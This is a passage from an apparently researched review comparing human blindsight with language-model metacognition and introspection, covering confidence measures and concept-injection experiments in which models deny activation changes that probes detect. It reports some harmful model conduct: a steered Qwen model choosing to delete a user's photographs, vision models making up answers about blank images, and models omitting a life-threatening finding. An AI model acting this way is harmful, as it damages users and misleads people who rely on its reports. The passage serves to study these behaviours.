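| Correlation between betting and being correct | 0.52 | 0.30 |

If each correlation covers all the trials, then in the intact field GY bet on about 80 per cent of his correct choices and 22 per cent of his wrong ones. In the blind field, he bet on about 76 per cent of his correct choices and 42 per cent of his wrong ones. He was therefore worse at picking which answers to bet on in the blind field.

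GY rarely reported seeing stimuli in his blind field, but his bets there still correlated with his accuracy, so they did not meet the zero-correlation criterion. A model whose confidence tracked its accuracy less closely on some questions would match him better than one whose confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

Confidence can also differ from experience. *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness*, a reply to the 2007 experiment, makes this objection in its title.

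### Type-2 sensitivity and task accuracy

Type-2 sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, while calibration is how closely the stated percentages match the actual success rate. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe someone who is always 100 per cent confident when right and 99 per cent confident when wrong. This person has perfect type-2 sensitivity but terrible calibration.

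GY's two correlations can be compared because he was about equally accurate on both sides. When accuracy differs, the more accurate subject will usually also have more informative confidence. Suppose two observers, one with a d′ of 1 and the other with a d′ of 3, each decide which of two stimuli appeared. Both use all of their evidence, favour neither answer, and base their confidence on how far the evidence lies from their criterion.

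| | Correct answers | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Observer with d′ = 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| Observer with d′ = 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

The second observer's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better, but both observers do as well as their evidence allows. When the second observer makes a mistake, the evidence is usually close to the criterion, so confidence is low. The first observer more often has misleading evidence that is far from the criterion.

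Psychologists allow for this with meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings in the data. Metacognitive efficiency is then

efficiency = meta-d′ / d′.

Both observers in the table have an efficiency of 1. If the second observer's confidence were only as informative as the first's, their meta-d′ would be 1 and their efficiency about 0.33. The correction isn't perfect, because efficiency can still vary somewhat with task performance and with an observer's general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings.

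Servajean and Servajean measured efficiency in three language models, using three tasks with two possible answers each. The models judged whether a passage was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from a sentence. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The first task had 20,000 trials, and the other two had 10,000 each.

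| Model | Task | d′ | AUROC of confidence | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
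| Mistral Medium | Positive or negative | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mistral Medium | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Medium | Missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

DeepSeek's AUROC falls from 0.80 in the first task to 0.57 in the third, but its efficiency is almost the same in both. The fall therefore mainly reflects the third task being harder for the model, rather than a loss of self-knowledge. The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek's confidence about positive and negative passages has a higher AUROC than Mistral's about speech and writing, but a lower efficiency.

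All nine efficiencies are clearly below 1, so the models' ratings left out some of the information behind their answers. None is close to 0, so when the models chose well on these tasks, their ratings also partly separated right answers from wrong ones.

The models also changed their criterion when a prompt warned that one of the two answers was high-risk, usually giving that answer less readily. In the task with the missing "the", GPT-5's criterion moved from −1.43 to 0.77 depending on which answer the prompt described as risky. The wording of a prompt can therefore make a model much more cautious, which is a reason to measure type-2 sensitivity as well as average confidence.

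### Confidence in probabilities and in words

Researchers can calculate a model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, or ask the model to state it. Dienes points out that a system can be strongly committed to something without representing itself as sure of it. A high token probability may be only this first-order commitment. A stated rating at least has the form of a second-order report, although a model could base it on how difficult the question looks.

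In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) studied token probabilities in four open models with about 8 or 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions from Natural Questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. Cacioli used the average log-probability of an answer's tokens to measure the model's confidence in it.

Meta-d′ does not suit open questions like these, because the model isn't deciding between two alternatives. Some researchers get around this by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two stimuli. But they then calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness, so the ratio no longer compares confidence with performance on a separate task. Cacioli used an information measure instead:

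information score = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before the confidence is known, and I is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The score is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it removes all the uncertainty. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent right in the more confident half of its answers and 20 per cent right in the other half, so 50 per cent overall. Its score is 0.28.

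| Model | Correct on trivia | Information score, trivia | Information score, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.108 |

More accurate models did not have more informative confidence. An earlier version of the work reported that ranking the models by accuracy gave exactly the reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. Cacioli withdrew this claim after finding that the automatic marking program often missed correct answers inside longer sentences. It rejected 53 per cent of one model's correct answers and 26 per cent of another's. Such mistakes can make a model's justified confidence look misplaced, or the reverse.

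Confidence was least informative on science and technology questions in all four models. Gemma's information score was 0.079 on those questions and 0.275 on popular culture questions. Raising the temperature lowered accuracy but barely changed the information score in three of the models. In the base version of Llama, confidence became more informative as accuracy fell.

Keeping only the more confident half of the trivia answers raised the base Llama's accuracy from 47.8 to 74.0 per cent, and Gemma's from 62.7 to 80.1. Token probabilities are useful for deciding which answers to trust. But the information score adjusts only for how often a model is right and, unlike efficiency, does not compare confidence with how much evidence the model had, so a low score could mean poor evidence or poor use of it.

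Another problem with stated confidence is that models mostly use only a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78 and 92 per cent of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68 per cent of its answers a rating of 100, and 79 per cent of those answers were right. The ratings still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88.

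Dai and Wang found that confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 20 gave higher efficiency than ratings from 0 to 100 in every model, for example 0.89 instead of 0.82 in Llama 4 Maverick. On a scale from 60 to 100, ratings clustered near the top and efficiency fell in all six models. However, Dai and Wang calculated both parts of the efficiency ratio by comparing confidence with correctness, the practice that Cacioli criticises, so their figures are not comparable with Servajean and Servajean's. The clustering does not depend on that calculation, and it means that a model's confidence may look uninformative because of the scale it has to use.

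### Acting on confidence

Animals can't rate their confidence, so researchers let them skip trials and check whether they skip the ones they would get wrong. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this idea for language models. In the Delegate Game, a model can either answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and its goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt includes the teammate's results on earlier questions. A model that can tell what it knows should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong itself.

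Ackerman tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on difficult science questions and obscure facts, both with and without answer options. The models could have decided which questions to keep by how hard they looked, so the analysis controlled for features such as topic, length and, for the science questions, human-rated difficulty. After these controls, many models still tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test. The relationship was weak, with a partial correlation of at most 0.3, and few models showed it on all four sets of questions.

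Correctness may be too strict a standard, because a model can be sure of a wrong answer. Ackerman also compared the decisions with the entropy of the model's earlier answer, which is higher when the model spreads probability more evenly over the options. The correlation reached nearly 0.5, again after controls, which now included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The models' decisions thus appeared to draw on some internal sign of uncertainty, not only on how hard the question would be for people.

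Some models rarely passed on a question even when the teammate had been right every time, which is another effect of the criterion. When a model almost always answers, there is little evidence of whether it can tell which answers it knows.

### Training models to report what they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models a factual question in one conversation and, in a separate one, whether they knew the answer. Gemini 3 Flash's yes-or-no reports matched whether it answered correctly on 91 per cent of questions, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-5.2. But Gemini answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly and its reports were "yes" for 96 per cent, so most of the matches would have occurred even if its reports were unrelated to whether its answers were right. Its type-2 d′, which measures how well the reports distinguish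 questions a model answers correctly from those it gets wrong, was 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.2.

Park and colleagues then trained five small open models. They made many copies of each model with small random changes, scored the copies and moved the model towards the changes that scored best. If a copy had claimed to know the answer, it earned two points for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Otherwise, it earned one point whether its answer was right or wrong.

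Type-2 d′ rose in every model, for example from 0.20 to 0.93 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The measure isn't adjusted for accuracy, which also rose in most of the models. But in Qwen2.5 1.5B accuracy fell from 43 to 42 per cent, so higher accuracy cannot explain that model's gain. The improvement also carried over to a new format. When Park and colleagues told Qwen2.5 3B to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, its choice of whether to answer matched its knowledge 78 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent before training.

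The model could have learned to claim knowledge of anything that looked familiar. To test this, Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then trained its self-reports only on ordinary trivia. Type-2 d′ for the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. This shows that the skill applies to newly learned facts, but it does not fully rule out familiarity. If most of the right answers came from the half it was taught, the model could predict which answers were right just by recognising those questions.

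These reports are also about a question rather than a particular answer. A stronger test of self-knowledge would check whether the trained model's reports predict its success better than a similar model's reports do. Ashuach and colleagues made a similar comparison between models using probes.

### Choices a model gets right but cannot generate

The comparison with blindsight depends most on questions that a model answers correctly in a forced choice but not in free generation. Researchers could test its confidence on them in three steps:

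1. Ask each question many times without options, and separate the questions the model almost never gets right from those it usually does.
2. In new conversations, offer two options for each question and ask for a choice and a confidence rating, or let the model bet on its choice.
3. Within each group, measure how well confidence separates right choices from wrong ones.

The wrong choices are essential. Low confidence in correct choices might reflect only a cautious criterion, or a sensible response to a lucky guess.

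Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading, because the model will probably choose more accurately on questions it can also answer without being shown options. If it chose correctly 69 per cent of the time in one group and 93 per cent in the other, even ideal confidence ratings would give AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.90 respectively. Researchers could make the accuracies equal by giving the easier questions more tempting wrong options, much as Persaud and colleagues used weaker stimuli in GY's intact field. Because each question has two options, they could also calculate meta-d′ in the standard way.

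Suppose a model chose equally accurately on questions it can and cannot generate answers to, but its confidence separated right from wrong choices only on those it can. The questions it cannot generate answers to would meet the zero-correlation criterion, and the pattern would resemble blindsight. If efficiency were lower on those questions but not zero, the pattern would be closer to GY's actual results. If confidence were equally informative in both groups, the model's failure to generate an answer would look more like a person's failure to recall a name they can recognise.

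None of these confidence studies makes that comparison. The closest is *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the Delegate Game, which used the same questions with and without answer options. Delegating improved the accuracy of eight of 11 models on multiple-choice science questions, but of only two on factual questions without options. Much of this difference came from models delegating too much or too little, or changing correct answers to wrong ones during the game. In both formats, most models' decisions to answer or delegate matched their earlier success on the questions better than chance. But the report does not give separate results for questions where a model could choose the correct answer but not generate it.

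The result could also depend on how confidence is measured. In a forced choice, the probability of the chosen option reflects the same signal strength that determined the choice, so it may distinguish right answers from wrong ones even if the model's stated ratings do not. If this happened on the same trials, it would suggest that information guiding the choice had not reached the rating. Researchers would first have to check that the model varied its ratings, because a model that always gave 100 would have an AUROC of 0.5 whatever information it had.

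## Do models deny events that their activations register?

Several open models answer that nothing has changed after researchers alter their activations, even though a probe can detect the alteration almost perfectly. But one of these models answers "yes" far more often when the prompt includes a suitable background text. Another always answers "no", but is less confident in that answer when something has changed.

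### Concept injection

In the experiments that most resemble tests of blindsight, researchers alter a model's activations on some trials, leave them unchanged on sham trials, and ask the model whether anything happened. The model's answer serves the same purpose as GY's commentary keys, and the researchers know exactly what they changed.

Lindsey (2026) introduced this design, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first published in 2025. To get a pattern for "all caps", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt. Lindsey then injected the concept by adding the pattern to the model's activations in a later conversation. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it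 detected one.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in Lindsey's experiment, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and injection strength. They did so in their opening words, before writing anything that could have revealed the concept to them.

Lindsey sets four conditions for calling such a report introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. That dependence must be internal, so a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output does not qualify. The model must also represent the state as its own. If researchers stimulate the activations for "love" and ask a model what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" only because that word has become more probable. Asking whether it notices an unusual thought is a better test, because the concept alone does not supply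 the answer "yes". However, Lindsey did not test the fourth condition directly.

Injection can also make a model's account of itself false. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if Claude had written it, and Claude then called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected "bread" into the activations before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude's statement about its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text.

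### A general shift towards "yes"

Sham trials can expose a model that always says "yes", but not one in which an injection makes "yes" more likely whatever the question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found this second problem in Llama-3.1-8B in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They injected a concept while the model read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought in that sentence. Without an injection, the model's score for "no" was 3.96 higher than its score for "yes". The strongest injection into the first layer reduced this lead by 3.19. Measured against its usual preference for "no", the model appeared to detect the injection with 97.3 per cent accuracy.

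The researchers then repeated the injections but asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The lead of "no" shrank by 3.22, slightly more than before. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same result for this model but cautions that much larger models may not have the problem. Lindsey also used control questions with the Claude models.

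Hahami and colleagues then used forced-choice tests, which a general shift towards answering "yes" cannot affect. They altered the activations for one of ten sentences and asked Llama which one it was. Llama chose correctly up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. When they altered two sentences by different amounts, it identified the more strongly altered one up to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Llama succeeded at both tasks only when they altered activations in early layers.

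This result resembles blindsight in that the model succeeds in a forced choice while its yes-no answer contains nothing specific to the question. However, the researchers did not use a common scale to compare the model's sensitivity on the two different questions, "which sentence?" and "did anything happen?" An altered sentence may also just attract more of the model's attention, which is close to the researchers' own explanation. The model could then pick out that sentence without detecting that anyone had altered it.

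### Reports at chance in eight models

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models from seven laboratories, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. The models worked on items from 12 standard tests, and reported whether their computation had changed and how sure they were. Most of the changes made to their activations had no particular meaning, and included setting them to zero, scaling them, adding noise and replacing them with other values.

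Every alteration had a matching sham trial with the same item. Ferrara also added random changes to check whether a model detected a particular alteration or just general damage. These changes were meant to disturb the output as much as the real alteration did, but they matched it in only one model. An unaltered copy of the model received only the visible text, to check whether the text itself revealed the alteration.

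None of the eight models' reports distinguished alterations from shams. The most precise estimate comes from 11,216 pairs of trials with Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, in which the reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. A statistical test put any advantage over chance below 0.0015. The comparison of all eight models had only 508 pairs, so its estimates for each model are much less precise. In further tests on three models, Ferrara altered other components at depths from layer 8 to layer 31, and the reports stayed at chance.

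Unusable replies were more common after an alteration than on sham trials, which complicated the analysis. Ferrara left them out of the main estimate, which gave a d′ of 0.004 for the two models. Counting them as reports of no change gave a d′ of −0.12. Neither value is evidence that the models could detect the alterations.

Probes did much better. At the altered layer, they separated altered trials from shams with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen and 75 per cent in Mistral. In later layers, they made no errors on 48 test examples. This is not very surprising, because Ferrara had put the difference in the activations, but it shows that the trace survived to the layers just before the answer.

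Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen to report alterations. It then answered correctly on all 100 altered trials and all 100 shams, even though the alterations were not ones used in training. Similarly, *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to name injected concepts, such as "volcano", that were not included in this training. Models can therefore report the information after such training. But the training may have created this ability, so these results do not show that the original models had access to the information and withheld it.

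The original Qwen model answered "no" on all 94 altered trials and all 96 shams for which it gave a usable reply, so its yes-no answers had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But its confidence in "no" averaged 0.86 on shams and 0.62 on altered trials, and separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647.

Ferrara treats the answer and the confidence as separate channels, one of which carries the signal. A very cautious criterion would produce the same pattern. "No, 62 per cent sure" expresses more doubt than "no, 86 per cent sure", so the two parts of the reply can be read as one graded scale, like the four-step scale that changed GR's results. On that scale, the model's sensitivity is

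d′ = √2 × z(0.647) ≈ 0.53,

which is low but not zero. Before calling this detection, researchers would need to ask the altered model an unrelated question, since an alteration might lower its confidence in any answer. Only one other model showed any sign of the effect.

This experiment nearly meets the requirements for a dissociation. It has matched trials and shams, and the report is about the event itself. But only the probe succeeds, as in Ding and Zhang's experiment.

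### A state that changes choices but not reports

In a later experiment, the altered state did affect what a model chose. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) took a direction in activations that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had linked to descriptions of pain, and added it to three models' activations while they worked on neutral tasks. Ferrara then asked the models what had changed and let them choose between pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing.

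Qwen2.5-32B did not choose "pain" on any of the 2,880 trials that used the pain direction. In the two smaller models, Ferrara compared reports made with the altered activations and reports based only on the text written under their influence. For each combination of emotion, dose and wording, the altered activations produced at most one extra correct report in 120. Yet a probe could tell pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy. When Ferrara trained versions of the smaller models to report the state, they did so on every new task.

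When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials with the pain direction and 16 to 29 per cent with the sadness direction. The state therefore affected the model's choices in a specific way, but the model did not report the state.

This is the closest parallel to blindsight among these experiments, but the choice of button does not test discrimination. A drug can change what someone decides without giving them any information about the drug. Deleting photographs is not a correct answer about pain in the way that GY's guesses were correct answers about the stimulus.

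The label "pain" is also uncertain. When Ferrara applied the direction to prompts ending in "I feel:", it produced words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but no words for physical pain. A model that rejected "pain" might therefore have been right. But all 17,640 reports from the standard version of Qwen2.5-32B stated that nothing had changed, which was wrong whatever the right label is.

Asking a model about its state can also change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, and used probes to measure the same states. Where the two measures were clearly related, probe readings taken before the question explained 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, and readings taken after it explained 13.6 per cent. Asking about the length of the model's last reply changed the probed states as much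 as asking about feelings did. A model's report may therefore match its state while it answers better than its state before the question. Ferrara allowed for this by also keeping the pain direction active during the question and the answer. At about the dose that the original researchers had used, the models still named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of trials.

### A signal that fades before the output

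In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B denies by default that a concept was injected into its activations, but can often report the injection when prompted differently. They injected concepts into the model's middle layers while it processed a first exchange, then removed the injection before asking about it. They fixed the text of that exchange in advance, so the model could not find the concept by reading its own words. They measured the probability that the model would answer "yes".

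With the basic prompt, this probability was 0.2 per cent on sham trials and 0.3 per cent after an injection. But the logit lens showed "yes" becoming more probable on injected trials from about layer 48 of the model's 64 layers. Its probability approached 100 per cent around layer 60, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

The researchers then added a document that explained how a model's later computation can draw on its earlier activations and quoted the summary of Lindsey's work. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9 per cent, while on sham trials it rose only to 0.8 per cent.

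The document made the model's answers more sensitive to the injection. If it had only loosened the model's criterion for saying "yes", it would have multiplied the odds of "yes" by about the same factor on trials with and without an injection. False alarms rose fourfold, so the rate of "yes" on injected trials would have risen from 0.3 to about 1.2 per cent. A test with only the basic prompt would have missed nearly all of the model's ability to detect the injection.

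The researchers also asked questions that had nothing to do with injection:

| Control question | Example | Largest change in "yes" after an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | Is the Earth a planet? | Less than 0.2 points |
| No agreed answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 points |
| Common misconception | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 points |

With the document, the answer to the question about injection changed by 39.1 points, more than any of these. But under several other prompts, the answers to the questions about misconceptions changed more than the answer about injection, so part of the effect may be that an injection shifts answers the model is unsure of. The effect does depend on what is injected. Across 16 prompts, real concepts raised the probability of "yes" by 21.1 points on average, compared with 0.24 for random noise of the same size.

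Pearson-Vogel and colleagues next asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected, giving it a numbered list in shuffled order. They read its choices at layer 62 with the logit lens, so the results describe the model's activations and not its final answers. They measured success as the mutual information between the injected concepts and the choices, which is 0 bits if the two are unrelated and 3.17 bits if they match perfectly. The result was 0.61 bits with the basic prompt, 1.05 with the document and 1.66 with the best prompt. With the best prompt, the readout identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent, but never "cats" or "bread".

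Identification of the injected concept was best with a prompt for which yes-no detection was at chance. This resembles type I blindsight, except that the successful choice comes from an intermediate layer rather than the model's own answer. The researchers accept that they have not ruled out another explanation, in which the injected concept remains in the activations and favours the matching number without the model representing that it was injected.

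### Why some studies find detection

Two other studies found that models could report concept injections. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate rates of detection with no false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an injection even when they could not reliably identify the concept, which is more like blindsense than blindsight. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as "apple".

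The table compares how often models reported a change. The sham result for Claude and the result for Gemma come from later papers' summaries of the original work.

| Study | Model | Alteration | Reported on altered trials | Reported on shams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Concept | About 20%, with the concept named | None in 100 trials |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Concept | 10.8% | 0% |
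| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, basic prompt | Concept | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | The same model with the document | Concept | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Ferrara | Qwen2.5-7B | No particular meaning | 0% | 0% |
| Ferrara | Mistral-7B | No particular meaning | 94.9% | 89.5% |
| Ferrara | Qwen2.5-32B | Pain direction | 0% | 0% |

The studies that found detection mostly injected concepts, which later layers can process like any other content, whereas Ferrara's first experiment mostly used changes without such content. Random noise also had little effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. This difference may explain some of the conflicting results, but not all, because the pain direction does have content and models did not report it.

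Model size may also matter. Ferrara's first experiment included no model above 15 billion parameters, whereas the models that reported injections had at least 27 billion. Qwen2.5-32B is larger than that but reported nothing in the pain experiment.

The effect of the prompt also varies between models. The document that helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lowered Llama-3.3-70B's average accuracy over injected and sham trials from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, largely because Llama answered "yes" on 97 per cent of shams. A failure under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot detect an injection. The pain result is stronger than most in this respect, because Ferrara tried three wordings and several other ways of asking, including free descriptions.

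Wording can also make the task easier but the results less informative. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", Qwen answered correctly 68 to 84 per cent of the time. It could have answered from the concept itself, without registering that anything unusual had happened.

Training may also have taught models to say "no". *qwen introspection*, a blog post about the same set-up, attributes the denials to post-training. Macar and colleagues raised Gemma's detection rate to 63.8 per cent by removing directions linked to refusals.

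### Unexpected objects under a narrow task

Models can also leave out things plainly present in their input. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) adapted the experiments on inattentional blindness by adding a yellow star or a faint disc to chest images and asking four models either to count the ribs or to describe everything in the image.

GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting ribs, but reported it in nearly every open description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 54 per cent of its replies to the counting task. Shin also tested images without an added object. In open descriptions, GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36 per cent of these, so some of its correct reports may have been false alarms. Even after allowing for false alarms, all four models could distinguish images with an added object from those without, with a d′ between 1.38 and 2.32.

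The effect was also large in written medical cases. Shin described a lung nodule and a life-threatening problem, such as a collapsed lung under pressure, then asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule. GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening problem in 8 per cent of cases, but did so in almost all cases when asked for every important finding. In a later test, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83 per cent of cases, even when told to report only the nodule.

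Shin's models left the star out of an answer about something else, which is not a denial. One objection to comparing them with people is that the models were just following instructions. Shin replies that people who miss the gorilla are also following instructions, because someone told them to count passes. But experimenters then ask those people whether they noticed anything unusual, and some say "no". Shin's models were not asked this after counting the ribs.

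Reply length supports this reading. Replies averaged 189 characters when Shin asked a single question about the nodule and 1,770 for the open request. The Claude models mentioned the dangerous finding more often as further questions made their replies longer. The experiment uses the same images in both conditions and includes images with no object, which meets two of the requirements for a dissociation. It lacks the most important one, a report of whether the model noticed the object.

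Asking the question afterwards would not fully solve the problem. A person can no longer see the gorilla when the experimenter asks about it, but the image stays in the model's conversation, so the model can process it again in light of the question.

### Descriptions of blank images

Some vision models answer questions about an image that is completely black. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked nine open models 1,000 questions each about things such as the number or position of objects, but replaced the images with black ones. In every model, a probe distinguished black images from real ones with at least 99 per cent accuracy.

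Hong and Quan also measured whether the black image affected the model's output. They checked whether it made statements such as "The image is completely black" much more probable, and whether it changed the probabilities of the words in the answer. This gave four outcomes across the 9,000 combinations of model and question:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| The model refused or said that the image was blank | 47.8% |
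| The blank image affected both measures, but the model made up an answer | 28.1% |
| The blank image made such statements more probable but barely changed the answer's probabilities | 18.6% |
| The blank image did not make such statements much more probable | 5.6% |

Earlier versions of the paper put the share of made-up answers in the second row at 75.9 per cent, because Hong and Quan had wrongly counted many refusals as made-up answers. They corrected the error and withdrew the claim that making up answers was the dominant behaviour. The rate also varies greatly between models. It was 71.8 per cent for Pixtral-12B and 0.9 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B.

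The probe's near-perfect score reveals little about these differences, because a black image is so unlike a photograph that almost any part of the activations should distinguish them. The probe succeeded in Molmo2-4B as it did in the other models, yet in 43 per cent of cases the black image did not make statements about blankness much more probable.

The 28.1 per cent are more interesting because the blank image did affect the model's output probabilities. In 20 of a sample of 25 such answers, human readers found no sign that anything was wrong with the image. But the models were asked only about objects in a picture. A model that makes up a count of dogs might still answer correctly if asked whether the image was blank.

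These answers also differ from blindsight in a more basic way, because GY denied seeing something that was there, while a model that counts dogs in a black image describes dogs that are not there and has no correct count to give.
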